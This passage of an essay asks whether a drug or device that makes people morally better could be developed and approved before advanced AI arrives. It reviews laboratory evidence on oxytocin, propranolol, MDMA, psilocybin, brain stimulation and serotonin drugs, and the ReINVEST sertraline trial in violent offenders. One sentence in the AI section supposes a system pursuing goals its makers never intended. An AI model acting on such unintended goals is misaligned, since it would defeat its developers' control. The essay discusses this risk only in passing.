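# Could a moral enhancer be approved before advanced AI arrives? Drug development times and AI forecasts compared

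## Moral enhancers and the objection that they would come too late

A moral enhancer is a drug, device or other biomedical means of making a person's motives or conduct morally better. Bioethicists took up the idea in the late 2000s, largely because they worried that technology had become so powerful that ordinary human selfishness and short-sightedness might be enough to end civilisation. The philosophers Ingmar Persson, of the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, of Oxford, concluded that the search for moral enhancers is urgent. The timing objection is that drugs take so long to develop that a moral enhancer would arrive too late to reduce the risk that prompted the search. This objection is strongest when the risk is advanced AI, because the dangerous period may be both soon and short.

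People disagree about what "morally better" means, so a definition of moral enhancement has to specify it. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) names two motives to strengthen: altruism, meaning concern that things go well for others for their own sake, and a sense of justice or fairness. Swimming lessons may help someone rescue a drowning stranger, but they are not a moral enhancement on this account because they do not make the person more willing to try. Threats of punishment do not fit the definition either. In a wider sense, Persson and Savulescu would also count a treatment that reduced greed or anger, if it gave the two central motives more influence.

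Persson and Savulescu are most interested in oxytocin, a hormone that rises naturally with sex and touch and can also be raised with a nasal spray. It seems to promote trust, sympathy and generosity, but the effect depends on who the other person is. In experiments, people who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one person of a different race to save a group than to sacrifice one person of their own race. A drug that worked this way might only deepen the partiality that Persson and Savulescu want to overcome.

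### Why Persson and Savulescu think the search is urgent

Persson and Savulescu first made the argument in their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* and stated it most fully in their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. It starts from the claim that harming is easier than helping. A driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but may never have the chance to save as many. Technology magnifies the difference. In the mid-twentieth century a handful of states acquired the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons; in this century, according to *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), perhaps millions of people will acquire comparable power. Persson and Savulescu's 2017 paper gives the example of Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox, a virus similar to smallpox, that killed almost every infected mouse. Their results then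 appeared on the internet. Once the means are that widespread, a very small number of malevolent people is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a million people could cause one and one in a million wanted to, the expected number of attackers would be one.

Persson and Savulescu also see a problem in everyone else's motives, which they think evolution fitted to life in small groups with simple tools, the way humans lived for most of their history. People care about relatives and acquaintances, much less about strangers, and hardly more about a hundred sufferers than about one. They favour the near future over the distant one. They feel responsible for what they do, but barely responsible for what they allow or for harms to which millions each contribute a little. These traits did little damage when people could affect only their immediate surroundings. Today they help to explain why rich countries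 do so little about climate change. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) divides the dangers in this debate into those that people built to be destructive, such as nuclear and biological weapons, and those that persist because people will not change their habits, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance.

Persson and Savulescu argue that education is too slow and too weak to rely on. They think moral progress since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technical progress because knowing what is right does not supply the motivation to do it. The summary of their book expresses doubt that education and social reform alone can work "swiftly enough to avert looming disaster". The bioethicist John Harris disagrees. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he holds that upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking ability are the only reliable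 moral enhancers now or in the foreseeable future. His chief example is racism, which he says education, public disapproval and legislation have reduced dramatically over the last hundred years. This may be good evidence that education works, but it supports Persson and Savulescu on speed, since a hundred years is longer than anyone in this debate wants to wait.

Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, citing the evolutionary origins of these traits and the similarity of identical twins. They conclude that biomedical means could, in principle, strengthen both traits. Given what is at stake, they argue, people ought to look for such means and use them alongside education if they prove safe and effective. This argument supports doing the research even if it has a poor chance of success.

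Proponents of moral enhancement have never claimed that success was near. Harris reproduces the 2008 paper's five claims, the fourth of which is that moral enhancement on the necessary scale is unlikely to be possible in the near future. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2011 that discovering and applying the techniques would take time, "quite possibly too much time". *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson, 2014) quotes a passage from the 2012 book in which they concede that nobody has found a means with precise enough effects and that perhaps nobody ever will. They attribute the lack of results to the field being tiny and young. In 2017, nine years after the 2008 paper, they described the research as "still in its infancy" and allowed that effective means might be decades away.

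### What changes when the risk is AI

A wait of decades was tolerable for the dangers that Persson and Savulescu mainly had in mind. They cite the British scientist Martin Rees, who in 2003 put the odds that present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty, and they add that they want humanity to survive for many centuries after that. If the chance of disaster were the same each year from 2003 to 2100, a total risk of 50 per cent would mean a risk of roughly 0.7 per cent a year. A moral enhancer that took thirty years to arrive would come too late for about 19 of the 50 percentage points of risk, but it could still help reduce the other 31.

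The risk from AI may not extend so far into the future. If the same fifty per cent fell entirely within the next ten years, the thirty-year enhancer would arrive too late to reduce any of it. Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work of human experts and affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The risk window is the period when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and nobody has yet made it reliably safe.

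The chance to use a moral enhancer against the danger from AI also ends permanently, whereas the nuclear danger persists. Advanced AI could leave nobody alive to enhance, or a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, may leave an enhancer with much less to do. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that such a system could reduce most other risks to humanity's survival. He also argues that delaying it could give people more time to make it safe, but would expose them for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Delay would also give the developers of a moral enhancer more time.

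In 2011, Persson and Savulescu named AI, along with nanotechnology and cyberterrorism, as something that many people might one day use to destroy life on Earth. A moral enhancer addresses such misuse directly by changing the would-be attacker. But much of the present concern about AI is that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, even if no one involved is malicious. A drug cannot improve the system's goals. It could help only indirectly, by making developers and officials less inclined to race each other and more willing to accept burdensome precautions. The enhancer has one advantage here, because relatively few people make the important decisions about advanced AI. It might be enough to reach some thousands of them, whereas the argument about weapons requires reaching almost everyone.

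The strength of the timing objection depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists (people who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority) consider AI the leading threat to humanity's existence this century. The paper challenges leading arguments for that view. If those challenges succeed, the older and slower dangers become relatively more important, and the timing objection is much weaker.

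### The science that would produce the remedy

Persson and Savulescu warned that cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve memory and reasoning, would speed up science and so put better weapons into the wrong hands. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that a biomedical moral enhancer would itself require major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might well accelerate. Slowing science down would therefore delay both the danger and the remedy. Fenton believes that Persson and Savulescu undervalue scientific progress, which might rescue humanity from threats such as climate change, and that holding it back carries its own risk.

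*The current debate*, a 2012 paper largely sympathetic to Persson and Savulescu, says that their published defence against Fenton left this point unanswered. Persson and Savulescu did concede something close to it in their reply to Harris, writing that it would hardly be coherent to suspend the cognitive enhancement that might be necessary to find a moral enhancer in time. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), think the problem remains. They describe a "spinning wheel of delays" in which the threats call for moral enhancement, which requires faster science, which has to wait for moral enhancement. They propose offering cognitive enhancement first, under regulation, to the researchers working on moral enhancers. The general population would get it later, and only if they also accepted moral enhancement.

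AI is now the most promising way to speed up the search for a drug, so the same progress that shortens the development of a moral enhancer may also bring forward the danger the enhancer is meant to address. Whether this helps or hurts the proposal depends on whether the enhancer's development or the danger advances faster.

### Compulsory or voluntary use

The 2008 paper concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement, if developed, should be compulsory. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, reject that. They start from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Guarding against the man-made ones seems to demand strong global surveillance and coordination, because a laboratory that makes pathogens, for example, is easy to hide. Humanity might then have to choose between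 extinction and a safe but totalitarian world. They propose voluntary moral enhancement as a third option, intended to instil a long-term perspective in decisions and respect for other people's liberty. They think compulsion would defeat the purpose, because taking away people's freedom is part of the harm that the programme should prevent. They say they cannot tell when their proposed goals will become fully achievable.

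The choice affects how fast an enhancer could spread. A mandate might reach more people sooner once in force, but someone would first have to pass it and then run it. Andersson objects that if people are as morally deficient as the argument supposes, the institution in charge of enhancing them will share their defects. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem. They accept that misuse is possible, but expect the practice to become more secure as it continues and more people are enhanced. That may be a good answer for a programme with a century to run, but it helps little if only the first few years of use matter.

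They also suggest in the 2017 paper that it could be justifiable to impose enhancement on children, for whom it is likely to work best. A child treated at five would need another twenty or thirty years to gain any influence over technology.

Voluntary use has a different weakness, since the people who most need improving may be the last to volunteer. One reader, commenting on Andersson's post, suggested that employers might prefer enhanced applicants for work in policing, medicine, teaching or finance. People would then take the treatment to help their careers, and each new user would add to the pressure on the rest. Another reader replied that employers might pay for loyalty rather than goodness. Either way, changing a profession through hiring would take years.

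### The objection as an inequality

An enhancer that follows the normal route for medicines arrives in time only if

**discovery + preclinical work + trials + review + spread < time left before the risk window closes.**

According to the timing objection, this inequality is false. Any new drug in the United States goes through the stages on the left.

| Stage | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
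| Discovery | Researchers look for a compound or device that shifts a moral motive in the right direction | They have a candidate worth developing |
| Preclinical work | Laboratory and animal studies examine the candidate's effects and safety | Human trials can begin |
| Trials | Phase 1 tests safety and dose, Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 seeks to confirm the benefit in large groups | The company has the evidence it needs to apply |
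| Review | The company submits a New Drug Application, the file in which it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval, and the agency examines it | The FDA approves the drug for an indication, meaning a particular condition and group of patients |
| Spread | Doctors prescribe the drug and people take it | Enough of the relevant people use it to lower the risk |

Adding the terms is a simplification because it assumes that the stages follow one another and that the first candidate succeeds. Most drugs fail at some stage, and their developers have to return to an earlier one. Repurposing an existing drug for a new use could make the first two terms much smaller. An enhancer that beat the deadline by a month would satisfy the inequality but achieve almost nothing, because better motives take time to produce better decisions. One that came into use halfway through the window could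 affect only the risk that remained.

People who say that moral enhancement would come too late may mean any of three things. Persson and Savulescu's remark about "too much time" covers both discovering the techniques and applying them, and either can fail without the other.

The boldest claim is that no enhancer will exist in time because discovery alone will take too long. This prediction about neuroscience is hard to establish, since a suitable compound might already be in use for some other purpose, with its moral effects unnoticed. A more modest claim is that no enhancer will be approved in time. Someone who makes this claim can grant that a promising drug exists today and point to the years that trials and review would take. The weakest claim, and so the easiest to defend, is that no enhancer will be widely used in time. This could be true even if the FDA approved one well before the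 window closed.

A moral enhancer could come into wide use without being approved as one, because doctors may prescribe drugs off-label, for purposes their approval does not cover. A medicine approved for depression, for example, could spread as a moral enhancer although no regulator had assessed it for that use. Slow approval therefore does not rule out people taking an enhancer before advanced AI arrives, but it does make it more likely that they would take one without large trials showing that it improves conduct.

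## What has been tested in the laboratory, and how far each candidate has got

Most candidates for a moral enhancer are existing drugs that researchers have given to healthy volunteers, usually once, before asking them to divide money, judge moral dilemmas or decide whether to trust a stranger. Doctors already prescribe several of these drugs for other conditions, so a developer could skip much of the preclinical work and perhaps Phase 1. But there is no evidence that any of them improves conduct outside the laboratory. The most serious attempt to find such evidence, an Australian trial of an antidepressant in violent offenders, took about fifteen years from its main grant to publication and found no effect on violent crime.

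### Oxytocin

Oxytocin helps other mammals to form bonds, apparently by weakening their natural tendency to avoid each other. *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a nasal spray of the hormone would have a similar effect in people. In the trust game it used, an "investor" receives 12 units of money and may send some or all of it to an anonymous "trustee". The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can then return any amount. Fifty-eight male students played as investors, half of them 50 minutes after a dose of 24 international units (IU) and half after a placebo. The oxytocin group sent 17 per cent more on average. Thirteen of its 29 members sent all 12 units, compared with 6 of 29 on placebo.

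The statistical evidence was weak. The reported p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if oxytocin had no effect) was 0.029, but it came from a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The trustees' behaviour matters more for moral enhancement, because a trustee who returns money gives up something he could keep, whereas an investor who sends it may only hope to profit. Kosfeld and colleagues also gave oxytocin to trustees, who returned no more than trustees on placebo. Even the experiment that made oxytocin famous therefore found that it increased trust but not trustworthiness. Kosfeld and colleagues pointed out that selfish people could exploit such an effect.

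Other teams struggled to repeat the result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* cites a 2015 review that counted six failed replications. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce an even larger effect from a different task, which measured trust by how far open volunteers left an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. Many experiments in this field were too small to be informative. Walum and colleagues estimated that the average study of healthy volunteers had a 16 per cent chance of detecting the effect it was looking for.

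Ernst Fehr, the economist who was senior author of the 2005 paper, then joined a much larger test, published in 2020 as *Oxytocin and Trust*. Declerck, Boone and colleagues registered their hypothesis and methods in advance and gave 677 men in Germany and Belgium either 24 IU of oxytocin or a placebo. Some of the men sat together at a table before the game, as in the original experiment, and the others never met. The team expected oxytocin to increase trust most among the men who had met, but found no effect in that group. An unplanned analysis suggested an effect among men who never met their partners and had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier. The team advised caution about that finding because they had not predicted it.

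Two later studies disagree about whether the effect was real. Kroll and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, ran a replication with 211 people and combined the results with part of the data from 2020. They found no increase in trust across the 532 participants. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, indicated that any effect was too small for most laboratories to study. In their own sample, they found no sign that a person's usual level of trust made any difference.

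Vogt, Bengart and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, fixing their hypothesis beforehand and recruiting only low-trusting men, 359 in all. Those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger than those on placebo. Pooling the data with an earlier sample of 219 raised the figure to 16.9 per cent, but that sample seems to come from the study that suggested the hypothesis, so 15 per cent is probably the fairer estimate. This is good evidence of an effect, but only in low-trusting men deciding how much money to entrust to a stranger. The paper appeared in August 2026, 21 years after the original.

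Nobody knows how oxytocin increases trust. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that it may lead people to expect more cooperation or make them less afraid of being cheated. The 2005 experiment counts against the first suggestion, because investors given oxytocin sent more money without expecting more back.

The direction of the effect also changes with the person and the setting. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which 60 men could earn money for their group by lying about their results in a coin-tossing task. The men on oxytocin lied more. The same review covers an experiment with 259 men and women, in which oxytocin made self-interested people more cooperative with a partner they had met and more selfish with one they had not. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their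 childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a dose increased charitable giving among men who had suffered more adversity as children and reduced it among those who had suffered less. Giving oxytocin to a whole population would therefore make some people kinder and others less kind, with no reliable way to predict how each person would respond.

Almost all of these experiments used a single dose. The best evidence on regular use comes from autism research, where doctors hoped that oxytocin would make social contact easier. *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues, 2021) reports a Phase 2 trial in which 290 patients aged 3 to 17 took the spray or a placebo every day for 24 weeks, with a target daily dose of 48 IU. Scores for social withdrawal improved by 3.7 points on oxytocin and 3.5 on placebo. *The effect of oxytocin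 nasal spray on social interaction in young children* reports a twelve-week trial in 87 autistic children that also found no overall benefit, although caregivers rated the youngest children, aged three to five, as somewhat more socially responsive.

These trials show that people can take oxytocin daily for months, which would allow a developer to begin at Phase 2. They also give little reason to expect that daily doses would produce a lasting change in social behaviour. However, an autistic child's difficulties are not moral failings, and the trials did not measure altruism or fairness.

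### Propranolol and tolcapone

Propranolol, a beta blocker, dampens the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. Doctors have prescribed it for decades for high blood pressure and anxiety. In *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias* (2012), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues reasoned that racial prejudice might depend partly on the emotional arousal that propranolol reduces. They gave 36 white volunteers a single 40 mg tablet or a placebo. The volunteers then took the implicit association test, which measures how much faster a person sorts faces and words when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do. The propranolol group did not show the usual bias, but the drug made no difference to the attitudes volunteers reported on a questionnaire.

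The propranolol result is striking, but it comes from about eighteen people per group. Scores on the implicit association test predict discriminatory behaviour only weakly, so the drug might have changed how quickly people reacted to faces without changing how they would treat anyone. Because propranolol has a long safety record, a sponsor could go straight to Phase 2, but a careful one would first pay for a larger replication that also measured behaviour.

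Tolcapone, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the brain, especially in frontal regions involved in weighing choices. Sáez, Zhu and colleagues, in *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans* (2015), gave 35 volunteers 200 mg on one visit and a placebo on another, and had them divide money between themselves and an anonymous person. They divided it more equally on tolcapone. This task comes closer than the trust game to measuring the sense of fairness that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen. But tolcapone can cause fatal liver damage, so doctors reserve it for patients for whom other drugs have not worked, and test their livers regularly. Regulators are unlikely to accept that risk in healthy people for a slightly more equal division of money.

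It is also unclear that more dopamine generally makes people fairer. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to trade off money against painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. On placebo, they gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger and 35 pence to spare themselves. On levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, they gave up about 35 pence for either. Levodopa thus removed their extra concern for a stranger's pain, whereas the other dopamine drug made people more egalitarian, so a developer could not simply look for a safer drug that raises dopamine.

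### MDMA and psilocybin

MDMA (ecstasy) releases large amounts of serotonin and also raises oxytocin. Users have long described feeling close to other people. In *MDMA enhances emotional empathy and prosocial behavior* (2014), Hysek, Schmid and colleagues gave 32 volunteers 125 mg of MDMA and a placebo on separate days. The drug made them share other people's feelings more strongly, mainly in happy situations, and the men also divided resources more generously. But it made the volunteers, particularly the women, worse at recognising fear, anger and sadness in faces. It is therefore unclear whether MDMA makes people morally better, since they may feel warmer towards others but miss signs of distress.

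The best behavioural result for MDMA comes from Gabay, Kempton and colleagues (2019), who had 20 men play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. On 100 mg of MDMA, the men cooperated more with trustworthy partners but not with untrustworthy ones. This selectivity is useful because a person who cooperated with everyone would be easy to exploit. However, the study was very small and covered only a few hours of intoxication.

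Psilocybin, the active ingredient of hallucinogenic mushrooms, acts on a serotonin receptor. In *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making* (2017), Pokorny, Preller and colleagues gave 32 volunteers a moderate dose and found that the volunteers responded more strongly to other people's emotions. The volunteers were no better at identifying those emotions, and their answers to moral dilemmas did not change.

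Psilocybin has an advantage over the other drugs in that people take it only once or twice, under supervision, and many say the experience changed them for months or longer. If the change included how they treat other people, a developer would not need to persuade healthy users to take a tablet every day. The evidence for this relies heavily on participants' own accounts, and participants know whether they took a hallucinogen. Psilocybin and MDMA have passed Phase 1 as psychiatric treatments, so a trial aimed at moral conduct could start with Phase 2.

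### Brain stimulation

Christian Ruff's group at the University of Zurich has published the most interesting recent work on brain stimulation. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, started from an association between altruistic choices and synchronised activity in a frontal and a parietal area of the brain. The frontal area is involved in considering other people's interests, and the parietal area, further back, accumulates evidence for a decision. They passed weak alternating currents through the scalp to synchronise the two areas in the gamma range, a band of fast brain rhythms.

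Forty-four people chose between ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner while they received this stimulation, stimulation at a slower rhythm, or none. The slower rhythm helps to rule out the possibility that any current through the scalp would have the same effect. Haseltine explains in *Can Brain Stimulation Make Us More Altruistic?* that people were more generous with the gamma rhythm than in the other two conditions, mostly when they were going to end up with less than their partner. When they had more than their partner, the stimulation made little difference. The opposite pattern would be more useful for moral enhancement, since the people best placed to help are those who have more. The Daily Star's *Synchronising brain activity makes people more generous!* describes the increase in altruistic choices as slight.

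The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the choices and concluded that stimulation made people give more weight to the other person's interests, rather than making their choices more random. Neuroscience News reports that they did not record brain activity during the experiment, so they have not confirmed that the current synchronised the two areas as intended. They also did not show that anyone remained more generous after going home. The University of Zurich calls the method a promising first step towards helping people with conditions such as autism and psychopathy.

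In an earlier experiment by Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr, *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (2013), stimulating a frontal area of the brain with direct current made people share more fairly when their partner could punish them, but less fairly when they were free to choose. The technique might therefore help to enforce rules, but its side effect on voluntary sharing means that it does not strengthen altruism.

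A stimulation device would follow a different regulatory path from a drug. Its developer would begin with small feasibility studies, roughly equivalent to Phase 1 drug trials, to test whether repeated sessions are safe and whether their effects last.

### Serotonin drugs

Serotonin is a chemical messenger that appears to help people and animals hold back from actions they associate with something unpleasant. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes experiments in which rats with depleted serotonin became insensitive to punishment, and people with modestly depleted serotonin no longer showed their usual hesitation when a bad outcome was likely. If harming someone is unpleasant to imagine, more serotonin might make a person less willing to do it. The obvious drugs to try are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), common antidepressants that leave more serotonin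 available between nerve cells.

In a 2010 experiment summarised by Bownds (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the SSRI citalopram, a comparison drug and a placebo. They then asked the volunteers about moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one innocent person to save five. Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers.

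It is hard to say whether this was a moral improvement. Rejecting an unfair offer costs the responder money but punishes the greedy proposer, so it helps to enforce fairness. Citalopram seems to have made people more reluctant to harm others but less willing to enforce fairness. A utilitarian would also object to their answers about killing one person to save five. The effects were strongest in people who were already highly empathic, which is unhelpful if the aim is to improve those who care least about others.

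The experiment with electric shocks gave a clearer result. People on citalopram gave up about 73 pence per shock to spare a stranger, compared with 44 pence on placebo, but they also paid 60 pence instead of 35 to spare themselves. The drug seems to have made people care more about preventing pain, both their own and a stranger's. That might reduce violence, even if it does not make people give more weight to others' interests relative to their own.

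### ReINVEST: sertraline in violent offenders

Researchers had linked low levels of a serotonin breakdown product to impulsive aggression, including in violent offenders. The ReINVEST trial tested whether the SSRI sertraline would reduce violent crime. Its organisers did not present it as moral enhancement, but a drug that stopped people from assaulting others would fit Persson and Savulescu's wider sense of the term, which would include reducing anger. The trial measured actual conduct over a year, which makes it much more informative than the games.

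*Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in New South Wales of men who had at least two convictions for violence and scored 70 or more on an impulsiveness questionnaire. The researchers screened 1,738 people. Those who qualified took sertraline for four weeks so that the researchers could identify men who reacted badly or did not want to continue. The remaining 630 then received either 100 mg of sertraline a day or a matching placebo for twelve months, and neither the men nor the clinicians knew which. The main outcome was a conviction for a violent offence committed within those twelve months. Because the researchers took convictions from the state's records, they could follow every man, including those who dropped out.

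| Outcome | Sertraline (319 men) | Placebo (311 men) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offence within 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| Violent offence within 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% | 1.03 (0.83 to 1.28) |
| Domestic violence offence within 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
| Domestic violence offence within 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |

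A relative risk of 1 means that the groups offended equally often, and the confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in offending from 33 per cent to 21 per cent, a reduction of more than a third. The interval for the main outcome rules out a reduction of more than a quarter, so offering sertraline to men like these, under these conditions, does not reduce offending by as much as the researchers hoped.

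It is less clear whether taking sertraline has that effect, because most of the men stopped taking it. By week 10 only 58 per cent were taking their tablets on at least five days a week, and by twelve months about 25 per cent were. In their original calculation, the researchers had assumed that about 4 per cent would not take the tablets or would switch treatments. Actual use may have been even lower than reported, because the researchers relied partly on the men's own pill counts.

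The domestic violence offences included breaches of protective orders and damage to property as well as assaults, and only about half of them also counted as violent. The difference was similar at 12 and 24 months, and it was larger among men who took more of their tablets. Butler and colleagues suggest that domestic violence may involve more of the emotional reactivity that sertraline can calm. But the 24-month comparison was not part of the original plan and only just reached statistical significance, and the difference between the more and less adherent men could easily be due to chance. That sertraline reduces domestic violence is a reasonable hypothesis for another trial.

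That trial would need about 600 men in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a fall from 35.7 to 28.2 per cent. ReINVEST recruited just under seven men a month. At that pace, recruiting 1,200 would take almost fifteen years.

#### What the placebo group revealed

The trial grew out of a pilot study in which 34 men took sertraline for three months, with no placebo group. The men became less impulsive, irritable and angry, and reported less assaultive behaviour, which encouraged the researchers to seek funding for a placebo-controlled trial. In that trial, impulsiveness scores fell by an average of 17.7 points on sertraline and 18.9 on placebo, though fewer than half the men completed the questionnaire at 22 weeks. The pattern was much the same for anger and aggression. The improvement in the pilot may therefore have had little to do with the drug.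 People selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to average next time, and men who know that a clinician expects progress may report progress.

Another possibility is that the trial itself helped them. Everyone in it received weekly telephone calls, monthly meetings with a clinician and access to a 24-hour helpline, and staff sometimes accompanied them to court or found them housing support. Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, compared men on placebo with men who had started the four-week run-in but never reached the main trial. After adjusting for differences in background, they found that the placebo group committed about 0.19 fewer violent offences and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences per man over twelve months. The men were not randomly assigned to these groups, and a man who keeps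 his appointments may be less likely to offend anyway. But if the support caused even part of the difference, it reduced offending more than the antidepressant did.

#### How long it took

The pilot's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, *Reducing impulsive behaviour in repeat violent offenders* (ANZCTR, 2008), shows that an ethics committee approved the pilot in December 2006 and that the first man joined a year later. Research Data Australia's *Reducing impulsive behaviour in repeat violent offenders* records the main trial's first grant, A$1.34 million for 2010 to 2017. The team registered the trial in April 2013, began randomising men that October and stopped in July 2021. The results came out in November 2025, about fifteen years after the grant and nearly nineteen years after the pilot's approval.

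Recruitment took almost eight of those years and ended because the money ran out, although the researchers wanted more participants to make up for the high dropout rate. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice says the state government began supporting the trial in January 2018 and had put in A$5.35 million by 2019. In 2021 the government released documents about the trial after an MP from the Greens, an opposition party hostile to the project, called for them. According to The Greens (2021), the state had committed A$6.9 million, and rescuing the trial would cost another A$13.5 million. The head of the state's crime statistics bureau had called further funding "throwing good money after bad" in an email.

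A rich company could have finished sooner by opening more sites, and most groups are easier to keep in a trial than men with repeated convictions. But the sertraline trial had advantages that a trial of a new moral enhancer would not have. The drug was already on the market, so the researchers did not need animal studies or first tests in people. The conduct they wanted to change was also common, easy to define and recorded by the courts.

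### Why a change in a laboratory game is not enough

To turn any of these findings into a product, a developer would first have to make the effect last. The oxytocin experiments measured behaviour within an hour or so of the dose, and Ruff's group measured it while the current was on. A decision about whether to release a dangerous technology may follow months of meetings, and an official would need to be more altruistic throughout them, or at least when making the decision.

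For most of the candidates, nobody knows what regular dose would produce a lasting moral effect, or whether any would. The brain often adapts to a drug taken every day. Doctors can adjust the dose of a painkiller by asking whether the pain has gone, but people cannot easily report how much more just they have become. Healthy users would also notice no symptoms returning if they stopped taking the drug. In ReINVEST, three-quarters of the men were no longer taking their tablets properly after a year, despite weekly calls and small payments for attending.

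A moral enhancer would also have to increase altruism towards the right people. For the risks that worry Persson and Savulescu, altruism is most useful when it extends to strangers, foreigners and future generations. Oxytocin has made men lie to benefit their own group, and MDMA increased cooperation only with partners who had already proved trustworthy. Greater loyalty to colleagues could worsen the race between AI companies or between countries.

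Success would also be hard to measure in a large trial. Violent reconviction is an unusually convenient outcome because it is frequent among repeat offenders. Serious wrongdoing by scientists, executives or officials is much rarer and often never comes to light. Suppose that 2 per cent of an untreated group would do something seriously wrong during a trial, compared with the 33 per cent that the ReINVEST team expected. To detect the same proportional reduction with the same statistical power, a trial would need about 4,800 people in each group, whereas the same formula gives about 210 for ReINVEST. Researchers could instead use a trust game or a questionnaire as the outcome and hope that it predicts behaviour. The ReINVEST results don't support that hope, since the men's questionnaire scores improved greatly whether or not they were on the drug.

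*Moral Enhancement Meets Normative and Empirical Reality* (2017), by Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine, reviewed the available drugs and stimulation techniques and concluded that moral enhancement was not feasible in the near future because the existing tools had either no morally enhancing effect or a harmful one. The strongest findings since then soften that judgement only a little. Low-trusting men seem to trust strangers somewhat more after oxytocin, and gamma stimulation can make people slightly more generous in the laboratory. A believer in moral enhancement could fairly reply that researchers have barely tried, since nearly all of these experiments were small and designed to understand the brain. This is a good argument for funding more research, but it also means that most of the work remains to be done.

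The starting points in the table below assume that a sponsor starts now and can rely on existing safety data. They are judgements about what each candidate's evidence would support, and a regulator might ask for more evidence.

| Candidate | Best evidence so far | Stage at which development could start |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin | Low-trusting men entrusted about 15% more to a stranger after one dose (Vogt and colleagues); 24 weeks of daily use did not improve social functioning in autistic children (Sikich and colleagues) | Phase 2, once someone has chosen a moral outcome to measure |
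| Propranolol | No implicit racial bias after one dose, in a study of 36 people | Phase 2, preferably after a larger replication |
| Tolcapone | More equal division of money after one dose, in a study of 35 people | Phase 2 on paper, but the risk to the liver probably rules it out; a safer relative would start at the preclinical stage |
| MDMA | More empathy and cooperation for a few hours, in studies of 20 to 32 people | Phase 2 |
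| Psilocybin | More emotional empathy after one dose, with no change in moral judgements, in a study of 32 people | Phase 2 |
| Brain stimulation | Slightly more generous choices during stimulation, in a study of 44 people (Hu, Moisa and Ruff) | Early feasibility studies, roughly equivalent to Phase 1 |
| Citalopram | Greater reluctance to harm other people or oneself after one dose (Crockett and colleagues) | Phase 2 |
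| Sertraline | No effect on violent offending among 630 men; a possible reduction in domestic violence (Butler and colleagues) | A trial of Phase 3 size for domestic violence; Phase 2 for moral conduct in general |

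## How long drugs take to reach approval and how many fail

A new drug takes about fourteen years on average to get from the laboratory to the market. Human trials and regulatory review take at least eight of those years. Only about 7 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 are approved. A developer who began with propranolol or psilocybin could skip the early stages, but would still face years of trials and would probably fail.

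### From the laboratory to the market

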